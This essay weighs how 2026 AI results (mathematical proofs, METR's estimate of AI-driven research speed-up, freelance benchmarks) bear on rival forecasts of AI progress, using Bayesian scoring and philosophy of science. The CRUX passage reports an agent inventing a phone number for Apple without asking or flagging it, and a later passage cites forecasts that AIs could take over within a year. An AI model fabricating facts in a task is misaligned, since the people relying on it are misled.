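In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, was proved with AI in November. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether a certain kind of operator on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that it need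 not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The forecast is about 2029, but AI is unlikely to lose this ability before then. A defender of the forecast could say that mathematics isn't a science, or that AI didn't work independently because people chose the problems and checked the results. The first defence seems weak to me, because the essay contrasted AI's abilities with the work that people would still have to do, and proving famous conjectures was clearly part of that work. The second is stronger, because choosing which questions to ask is a large part of science, and these results don't show that AI can do it well.

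The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky found that order more natural when he and Christiano discussed it in 2021. They never settled on probabilities, so the outcome favours him by an unknown amount.

### When both sides are surprised

A forecast that both teams got wrong can still help show which team is right, because the likelihood ratio depends on how wrong each team was.

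By definition, strong AGI could discover new science. Anyone who gave strong AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2029, as Kokotajlo might have done, must also have given AI at least a 35% chance of discovering new science by then. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 10%. Both sides would have thought this unlikely, but if it happened, Kokotajlo's forecast would gain 1.8 bits over theirs.

The other errors point the same way. If disappointment with GPT-5 moved an undecided reader a little towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a year of surprising successes should move that reader back.

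Mathematics is a special case, however, because a computer can check a proof instantly. AI can therefore practise mathematics much as AlphaZero practised chess. If Narayanan and Kapoor had applied their distinction between chess and self-driving cars to mathematics in 2025, they might have given these proofs a fairly high chance, and the proofs would now be weaker evidence against their view. If they use this argument now, they should also expect AI to take much longer to make discoveries on its own in laboratory sciences such as biology.

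Both teams may have shared a mistaken assumption. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was one of the few people to predict it, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Anyone who had given it a 70% chance by the end of 2026 would now have gained at least one bit on anyone who gave it 35% or less. So when two rival views miss in the same direction, we should take views outside the dispute more seriously and trust both rivals' dates less.

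### Two tests that Narayanan and Kapoor had named

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AI caught up quickly in 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. On 20 August, a bot led a public tournament on Metaculus, and bots held five of the top ten places.

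In 2025, de Neufville still thought that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 removed that doubt. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to match people if people are already near the limit. The prediction will start to separate the two views only if AI either improves until it clearly outperforms the best human teams or stops at its current level.

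For the other test, Narayanan had said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. This was an unusually good commitment because the deadline was close and the other team would probably have thought such an assistant more likely than he did. By the end of 2025, agents that could book a trip existed, but few people used them. Over the following months, millions of people began to use much better ones. Whether any of them "works out of the box" depends on how often it may fail, and Narayanan doesn't seem to have said what failure rate he would accept.

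### An agent publishes an app

In the joint essay, the six authors promised to work together on measures to distinguish the two futures. They do not appear to have published them by early December 2026. The closest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that involved four of the six. Kapoor and Narayanan designed it, Carlini commented on its first task, and Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed it.

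Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmark scores may overstate what AI can do on other tasks, because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can grade and developers can train AI on exactly such tasks. Scores may also be too low when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. CRUX instead gives an agent one long real-world task, lets people help with such obstacles, and studies the record of what the agent did.

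In the first experiment, in spring 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was easy. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent could handle the certificates, forms, privacy policy and Apple's review.

An AI agent built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it couldn't find login details it already had. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for the real one, which the researchers only noticed later. The app has a sound switch that does nothing. The experiment cost about $1,000. Making and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Setting up the agent took the researchers another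 eight hours.

Both teams could have predicted this result. The agent completed a tedious real-world errand, which suggests that benchmark scores reflect something useful. It also made up a fact and carried on, much like the AI in the joint essay that claims to have booked a flight. Neither team published a probability of success beforehand, so we can't calculate how much the result favours either one, if at all.

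The larger problem is that the teams disagree about reliability, but Kapoor and colleagues ran the full task only once. Suppose one side thinks the agent succeeds 99% of the time and the other thinks 60%. One success provides only 0.7 bits of evidence for the first side, while one failure would provide more than five bits for the second. Ten successes in a row would provide about seven bits for the first side. With cheaper monitoring, ten runs might cost a few hundred dollars, though Apple might reasonably object to the repeated tests.

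Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single run can't measure average performance or compare models. They mainly wanted early warning of what AI can do under favourable conditions, which is a sensible purpose but a different one from finding out which view is right. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that people had drawn opposite conclusions from earlier experiments of this kind. In one, Carlini had used Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was impressive, but users complained about basic failures and poor quality. Kapoor and colleagues thought people would have argued less if the experimenters had said in advance whether they were testing how long an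 agent could work productively or whether it could make software that people would want to use. They planned a new experiment every month or two, including some on AI R&D automation.

### What to count inside the companies

Experiments like these show what AI can do, but Kokotajlo's forecast depends on how much research AI is actually doing and how much faster the research goes as a result. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this. Some require experiments or staff surveys, and others use records that companies already have. Their purpose is to help companies and governments oversee AI research, but several of the metrics should also behave differently on the two views:

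| Metric | If AI is taking over research | If people remain the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Results of AI alone compared with people and AI together | People stop adding anything | Mixed teams stay ahead on messy tasks |
| How researchers spend their time | Time on nearly every task falls | Time piles up on the few tasks AI can't do |
| Number of researchers | Falls, or stops affecting progress | Holds steady or rises |
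| Share of research spending that goes to computing power | Approaches 100% | Levels off |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster and faster | Falls at about the usual rate |

No single metric is enough. Computing power's share of spending, for example, can rise simply because chips become more expensive. Wiblin (2026) notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the cost of renting a common 2022 AI chip had risen 50% since December 2025. If a company spent $60 million on computing power and $40 million on researchers, a 50% price rise would increase computing power's share from 60% to 69% without any automation.

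Chan and colleagues think companies could easily report headcount, spending and how they use their computing power. Experiments that compare people and AI would be more informative but much more expensive, and companies might not publish unflattering results. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially.

The AI Futures Project now prefers a simpler quantity, which is how many times faster AI makes the programmers at AI companies. But nobody knows its present value. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated it at 2, while METR's research suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. In April, Anthropic's staff had estimated it at about 4.

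Kokotajlo assumed that the gain (the factor minus one) doubles every five months and that AI could fully replace human programmers at a factor of 20. On those assumptions, AI would reach that point in autumn 2029 if the factor was 1.1 in August 2026, in about May 2028 if it was 2, and in autumn 2027 if it was 4. Uncertainty about the starting factor alone therefore moves the date by two years, and all three dates assume that the doubling continues, which is in dispute.

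### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most important new measurement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. After spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the scores come from an internal index that combines many tests, and their rise sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR's 95% interval for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8 times, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR concluded that changes in the growth of computing power couldn't explain the speed-up, and guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of it was due to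 AI.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's speedup for the end of 2026 is higher, at 1.9 times, but it covers only research on algorithms, while METR's figure covers the whole rise in scores, part of which comes from computing power. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, research on them would have to go about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

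Kokotajlo's team had not expected this so soon. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that before 2029 there would be a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. After METR's report, everyone on the team who signed the update thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down.

In the joint essay, both teams had said that automating parts of research would speed it up, but not dramatically. If 1.7 counts as dramatic, both were wrong again. Narayanan and Kapoor were probably more surprised, because they expected automation to take over research gradually and had said that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. METR's report is some evidence against them, because it suggests that AI has begun to improve AI at a noticeable rate.

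But a speed-up of this size doesn't show whether an explosion will follow or AI's share of the work will stop at 90%. By Amdahl's formula, research would go 1.7 times as fast if AI did 42% of the work instantly, and at that stage the two cases would still look the same.

Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, and AI does best under those conditions. Wiblin had made a similar point about METR's earlier measurements of task length. The people whose times METR used for comparison were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. The tasks that AI completes half the time split roughly evenly into those it always completes, those it sometimes completes and those it never completes, so more attempts won't help with all of them. Wiblin listed the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions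 in forecasting AGI.

Outsiders also can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause, saying it could help other developers move faster. The estimate that 80% of the speed-up is due to AI is an acknowledged guess. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be between 1.24 and 2.6. At the bottom of that range, *AI 2027* would still have predicted faster progress than has occurred.

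### Paid projects and finished products

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on the kind of messy work that METR's index mostly leaves out. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and records how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

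This is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain than another high exam score, because they had said that exams leave out most of what professionals do, and these projects are real work that someone paid for. They can still answer that a freelance project usually comes with a clear brief, while most jobs involve knowing a company and its customers over a long time. If they are right, scores should keep rising while freelancers move to other parts of the work, but if Kokotajlo's team is right, AI should soon take over those parts too.

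*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six models on work done by Epoch's own researchers. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

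These weaknesses matter for the forecast about new science, because a researcher who can't tell which findings are important would struggle to work independently. Epoch AI's grades also separated two models that were roughly tied on its index of benchmark scores. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Benchmark scores evidently left out something that mattered to the people who needed the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued.

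The gap between doing tasks and finishing products also appears in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Amdahl's formula would give a 30% increase in releases if coding became 2.8 times as fast and had made up about 36% of the work of releasing software.

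This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of progress in stages, where each stage delays the next. But it hardly counts against the view of Kokotajlo's team, who also expected AI to spread slowly until it had automated AI research. A more useful version of the study would compare the growth in code and experiments inside an AI company with the growth in finished improvements to its models.

Revenue is even harder to interpret. In his exchange with Kokotajlo and Lifland on Second Thoughts, Newman said the companies' revenue was crazily high for such a young technology but crazily low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. Kokotajlo thought revenue was fairly directly related to what AI can do in the real world, and Lifland thought its rapid growth should count for far more than stories about businesses struggling to use AI. In 2021, Christiano had hoped that betting on revenue would prevent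 such arguments, but five years later people who agreed on the figure still disagreed about what it meant.

### Changes of mind

Some prominent people changed their forecasts substantially in 2026. In the first three months of the year, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The same team had moved its dates later during 2025. Revising a forecast when evidence comes in is sensible, but anyone scoring the team has to decide in advance which month's forecast counts.

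The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his view more sharply. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025, Patel's interviews had led many people in the industry to think that AI couldn't do important jobs without a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning as it worked. Two months later, agents became much more useful without any obvious advance of that kind. Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

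Christiano now also expects very rapid progress very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Progress can be gradual and still arrive soon, so this doesn't mean he has adopted Yudkowsky's view. But if world output began to double every year at that point, it would not have first doubled over a four-year period, so takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's own 2018 test.

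Other people saw the same results and changed their views much less. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

That last number is close to what people had been looking for since 2021. Kokotajlo's team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so they would probably give Erdil's event a much higher chance, although it requires more than skill at AI research. If they gave it 60%, the likelihood ratio would be three to one in their favour (1.6 bits) if the event happened, and two to one in Erdil's favour (one bit) if it didn't. Either result would provide at least as much evidence as the Olympiad gold medal did, and everyone would know the answer by the start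 of 2029.

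## What near-term agreement implies about testing either view

At the end of 2026, defenders of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* could each list forecasts that had come true, and the two lists would overlap a great deal. For example, both teams expected companies to adopt AI gradually at first, so gradual adoption in 2025 can't show which team is right about 2035.

### What a shared forecast confirms

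An event that both views thought equally likely leaves the odds between them where they were, however much it surprised everyone else.

Both sides still have reason to feel vindicated when a prediction they share comes true, because it counts against other views. Suppose an observer gives 40% to the fast-takeoff view, 40% to the gradual-progress view, and 20% to a third view on which AI will soon stop improving. Some advance had an 80% chance under each of the first two views and a 20% chance under the third. After the advance, the observer should give the first two 47% each and the third 6%. The first two have each gained seven points but remain equally likely, so their supporters are right to feel confirmed only about what the two views have in common.

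Even if both sides expect no takeoff in a given year, a year without one is slight evidence against the view that takeoff could begin at any time. Suppose the chance of takeoff starting in any given year is 5% on the fast-takeoff view and 0.5% on its rival. The chance of no takeoff over ten years is then 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, on the first view and 95% on the second. A decade without takeoff would therefore provide about two-thirds of a bit of evidence against the fast-takeoff view. A single year provides about a tenth of that, which is too little to notice. If someone never gives a yearly probability, a year without takeoff can't be counted against their view even by this small amount.

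### Theories that part late

A view can be meaningful and true long before anyone can test it. In the early nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about whether light was a stream of tiny projectiles, as Newton had thought, or a wave. Both theories explained why light bends when it enters water, and both could give the right angle, but light would travel faster in water than in air under the projectile theory and more slowly under the wave theory.

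Water has a refractive index of about 1.33. The projectile theory therefore predicted that light would travel 1.33 times as fast in water as in air, and the wave theory predicted 0.75 times as fast. These predictions differ by a factor of almost 1.8, but for decades nobody could make the measurement. François Arago proposed a method in 1838, and in 1850 Léon Foucault used a modified version to show that light travels more slowly in water, as the wave theory predicted.

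The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, discusses this case and another in which the rival predictions were much closer together. According to Kepler's laws, each planet orbits the sun in an ellipse. If Newton's theory of gravity is correct, Kepler's laws can't be exactly true, because the planets also pull on each other. But the orbits predicted by Kepler and Newton differ so little that Kepler and his contemporaries could not have detected the difference with their instruments.

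Like these orbits, the exponential and hyperbolic curves of AI progress differ from the start, but at first by less than the measurement error. People who only compare benchmark scores therefore have to wait for the curves to separate. But the two sides already disagree about how much automation can speed up research. People who measure what AI contributes to research are trying to test that disagreement directly, as Foucault did in the dispute about light.

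Before 1850, physicists on both sides could say which result would count against them. Narayanan and Kapoor have done something similar. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo's team thinks this is more likely than not. Suppose the team gives it 60%, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 5%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will favour the team by 12, or about 3.6 bits. Otherwise, it will favour Narayanan and Kapoor by about 2.4, or 1.2 bits. Either result would be better evidence than the Olympiad gold medal, but we couldn't confirm that strong AGI had failed to arrive until late 2035.

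But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. If so, its arrival is a poor condition for deciding that their view has failed. They would do better to name something easier to observe, such as AI companies continuing to make rapid progress after replacing nearly all their researchers.

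Physicists could also wait for Foucault's experiment without serious harm, but if Yudkowsky is right about AI, the observation that proves it may come too late for anyone to use.

### How much confidence is left

In the meantime, each side's confidence has to come mainly from theoretical arguments and priors (what people believed before seeing the evidence). To go from even odds to 95%, a person needs evidence that favours one view by 19 to one, which is more than four bits. The only bet that Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on provided one bit, and its connection to takeoff was doubtful.

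The strength of an argument as evidence depends on how much more often people find such good arguments for true conclusions than for false ones. If the ratio is three to one, a good argument should move an undecided person from 50% to 75% confidence in its conclusion. Moving them to 95% would require a ratio of 19 to one.

Nobody knows the ratio for arguments about the distant future of AI, and the record of other long-range forecasts doesn't help much. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser explained that such forecasts are often too vague to score. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was clear enough, and its figure of 6.35 billion was only about 4% too high. But most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, and forecasters of strong AGI have no comparable advantage.

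According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group in the 2023 study of AI risk was more willing in general to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. One commenter on the study suggested that the concerned group needs a longer argument because it is predicting a break with history, whereas a skeptic can say that nothing like this has happened before. Another commenter thought this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

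Both comments seem right. Someone may need a long argument to support a claim, but that doesn't make the argument reliable. If it has five necessary steps and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all five are right is only about 59%. This doesn't automatically favour the skeptics, because a confident forecast that people will stay in charge for centuries also relies on several assumptions.

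Even people who distrust all these arguments need a starting assumption. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. Each comparison leaves out something important, and the next few years may not show which is better.

An outsider might therefore reasonably favour one view by three or four to one. Starting from even odds, reaching 99% confidence would take more than six bits of evidence, and neither side has shown where that evidence would come from. This limit applies to broad views like these. An outsider can reasonably assign a tiny probability to a very specific story, such as AI killing everyone in a particular month, because there are so many alternatives.

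### What to blame when a forecast fails

Even when the forecasts differ, a failed one may do little to settle which view is right. Duhem pointed out that physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also rely on many other theories and on assumptions about their instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these premises is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from the state of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece.

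Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast of how much AI would speed up research received a grade of 17%. The forecast depended on assumptions about how much AI was already helping in early 2025, how quickly that help would grow, and how to measure it. They blamed their estimate of the starting point, and METR's randomised trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down, gave some independent support for this. But the trial couldn't show that they were right about growth, and errors in both assumptions could have produced the same low grade.

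Duhem's argument lets people save a view by changing something else only if the change fits everything else they know. *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that people often misread Duhem as saying they can save any view they like this way. If METR's trial had found a large speedup, Kokotajlo and Lifland could not easily have blamed the starting point.

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to choose between revising Newton's theory and adding an assumption to keep it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. It wasn't there, and Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory. Both assumptions were reasonable at the time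 because astronomers could test them by looking for the planet.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed a standard of this kind in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). Scientists protect the central claims of their research programme by adjusting the assumptions around them. Lakatos called a programme progressive if these adjustments lead to new and unexpected predictions, at least some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away old failures.

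Christiano's response to EfficientZero does fairly well by this standard. He attributed the program's sudden gain to how few people had worked on learning Atari games from so little play. This implies that jumps of this size should be rarer in crowded fields, which others could check. He also bet that the paper would not be crucial for making robots work. But he never defined "crowded", so he could call a field uncrowded after seeing a jump in it. To prevent this, someone could count the researchers in several fields before looking at the fields' results.

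In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose using Lakatos's idea to score both sides of a dispute. Reviewers would record how forcefully each side dismisses unwelcome results and how actively it proposes new hypotheses that could fail. Tetlock and colleagues admit that reviewers will sometimes disagree, but expect the worst offenders to stand out. Under this scoring, Christiano would lose a little for explaining away the result and gain something for the bet about robots.

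Deborah Mayo, another philosopher of science, calls a test severe if it would very probably have exposed an error in the claim, had there been one. Passing a test that is not severe gives little reason to believe the claim.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a chatbot is different from changing how you work, and that two months is too short for that harder change to begin. They are right that this is not a severe test, because ChatGPT could have gained users just as quickly whether businesses would take two years or twenty to reorganise around AI.

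Narayanan and Kapoor's own figure for how few ChatGPT users chose "thinking" models has a similar weakness. They also report that GPT-5 dramatically increased the use of these models by choosing between models automatically. The original figure could therefore have been just as low if people were willing to use better AI but ignored the menu for selecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that improving products is one of the slow stages in their account, but in this case it took about a year, which is a short delay for a theory about decades.

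None of these standards establishes exactly when someone should give up a view. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot kept adding corrections to the projectile theory while Augustin Fresnel produced new experiments that favoured waves. Biot gave up the theory after Foucault's experiment, although he could have kept it by changing some other assumption. Duhem thought the decision was a matter of good sense, and that vanity can delay it. He also warned against treating the surviving theory as proved, since there may be a third possibility. James Clerk Maxwell later explained light as an electromagnetic disturbance, which neither side had considered.

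### From next year to the next century

Nobody can score the long-run claims yet, so one alternative is to score the people who make them on their short-term forecasts. The best reason to do so is that people often use the same methods and models for both kinds of forecast.

Suppose someone's claim about 2050 has an 80% chance of being true if their model of AI progress is right, and a 30% chance if it is wrong. An observer who gives the model even odds should give the claim a 55% chance. If the person's near-term forecasts then do well enough to double the odds on the model, the claim's probability rises to 63%. Doubling the odds takes one bit of evidence about the model, but that provides only half a bit about the claim. If the claim depends less on the model, with chances of 60% and 50%, the same forecasts provide only a tenth of a bit about the claim.

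Tetlock and colleagues found some evidence that an early advantage can last. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. They scored the forecasts in 2022. Specialists in proliferation did better than the generalists, and their accuracy held up fairly well over 25 years. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and everyone's accuracy declined about 2.5 times as quickly as on proliferation. But the researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly and gave forecasters a chance of success, and the sample was small.

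The results on nuclear war are less encouraging. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance of one within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' 100-year estimates were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help in choosing between their long-run views. This is the reverse of the AI debate, where people agree about the near future and disagree about the distant future, but the near-term scores were no more useful here.

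Longer forecasts also depended more on general theories. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile expected a higher risk of war, and that correlation rose from 0.55 for ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for hundred-year ones.

The specialists' good score also depended on history turning out well. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others. Someone who gives a catastrophe a low probability will look accurate in every year before it happens, even if the risk was high all along. The same is true of people who think AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

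For AI, the most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their forecasts of long-term risks. This is a fairly weak test, because 38 questions leave a lot of room for luck, and the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. A larger set of questions might reveal a link.

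Forecasting technology may also require different skills from forecasting how people will respond to it. In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay forecasting the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say, as Kokotajlo has conceded, that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Their dispute with Kokotajlo's team involves both subjects, so the essay's accuracy about technology is only a partial reason to trust the team's forecasts.

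The choice of questions can also affect who looks better. Experts in the tournament made more accurate forecasts about AI than superforecasters did. On clean energy, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. General enthusiasm for technology would have made forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on clean energy.

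Choosing the questions after the outcomes are known makes for an even weaker test. Suppose two equally good forecasters disagree on 20 questions, and each is equally likely to come closer on any of them. Each has a better than 99% chance of coming closer on at least five, so both could probably publish an accurate list of five questions on which they beat the other.

A good record of forecasting AI benchmark results is a good reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast. It is a weaker reason to trust their date for strong AGI, and hardly any reason to trust their opinion on whether people will keep control of it.

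### Better tests

People can still learn more from the years in which the two views mostly agree if they say in advance how much an event would change their minds, as Christiano did before the Olympiad. Otherwise they can decide afterwards how much it should count. A reader of the joint essay suggested two good questions to use. One was whether an AI could handle complicated travel bookings after seeing ten examples instead of 10,000. The other was whether the world would still count as normal if AI did 60% to 70% of the work of AI research while people supplied the creative ideas.

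Anyone who makes such a commitment should also say what they will conclude if the event doesn't happen, which is easy to forget. If there is a 20% chance that an event will happen and raise your estimate from 30% to 50%, its absence should lower your estimate to 25%. Committing to both updates doesn't make a weak test stronger, and people may predict their own reactions badly, as the 2023 study suggested.

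Many small bets are better than one large one because a single lucky guess matters less. The two sides can also take turns choosing questions they expect the other to get wrong, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend as a way to balance the two sides' biases. But the answers to questions about AI tend to be correlated. If each pair has a correlation of r, the average score on n questions is only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty questions are less informative than five independent ones, and no number of them could be more informative than five.

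Conditional forecasts can reveal disagreements that don't show up in ordinary forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the government has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does.

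The government survived and tested a bomb in 2006. Its survival favoured the second person by 4.5 to one, and the test then favoured the first by the same amount. Overall the outcome favoured neither, but each learned that they had been badly wrong about something. However, nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition occurs, so forecasters who say what would follow from an event with a 10% chance will usually not find out who was right.

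Tests of mechanisms, like Foucault's, are the most promising of these methods because they can provide evidence while the overall forecasts still agree. Toner and colleagues suggest recording how often people at AI companies review or correct AI's work, and the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. Both measures would require the companies to share the figures, and each covers only one part of the process. Even if AI deserved the credit for 90% of improvements, people could still disagree about whether it would ever manage the rest.

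### Decisions in the meantime

Some decisions can rest on what the two sides already agree about. In their joint essay, both sides support stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for independent safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also think people should treat every current AI system as possibly misaligned. Both want AI companies to be open about their progress, but for different reasons, which legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement. Kokotajlo's team expects that companies could set off an intelligence explosion in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the explosion would happen, but agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

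All six oppose giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, but Kokotajlo's team thinks it might make sense to hand over important decisions later, if people have rigorously shown that the AI is safe. All six also support alignment research, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects, while Kokotajlo's team expects those to fail as AI becomes superhuman. A government could use their shared position to justify rules for today's systems, but not to decide how much to rely on those other controls once strong AGI arrives.

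In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies. This is hardest when a policy makes sense on only one view and takes years to prepare. If both views make the same predictions for the next two years, waiting two years will provide very little evidence about which is right.

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would halve a possible loss of 100 units. It is worth having if the chance of that loss is above 2%. Waiting two years while both views' forecasts come true would barely change that probability and would delay the safeguard by two years. Waiting makes sense if a test of mechanisms might move the probability across 2%, or if the safeguard will soon be much cheaper. It makes less sense to wait just to see which view turns out to be right.

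Toner and colleagues think the possibility of an explosion justifies some preparation now, even though participants at their workshop disagreed about how likely it was. AI research could speed up enormously inside companies while outsiders saw few effects, until the resulting systems suddenly had a large impact. Governments would have more time to respond if the systems needed new data and practice before they were useful elsewhere, but governments can't count on that delay.

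The AI Futures Project has proposed a much larger step. Under its Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and locate all existing ones. Because the two countries don't trust each other, the arrangement would have to work even if each expected the other to try to cheat. People who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 can't wait until the two views make different predictions before starting on this, but Narayanan and Kapoor have no such deadline. Both teams also think that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, so both should count any restriction that slows it as a drawback.

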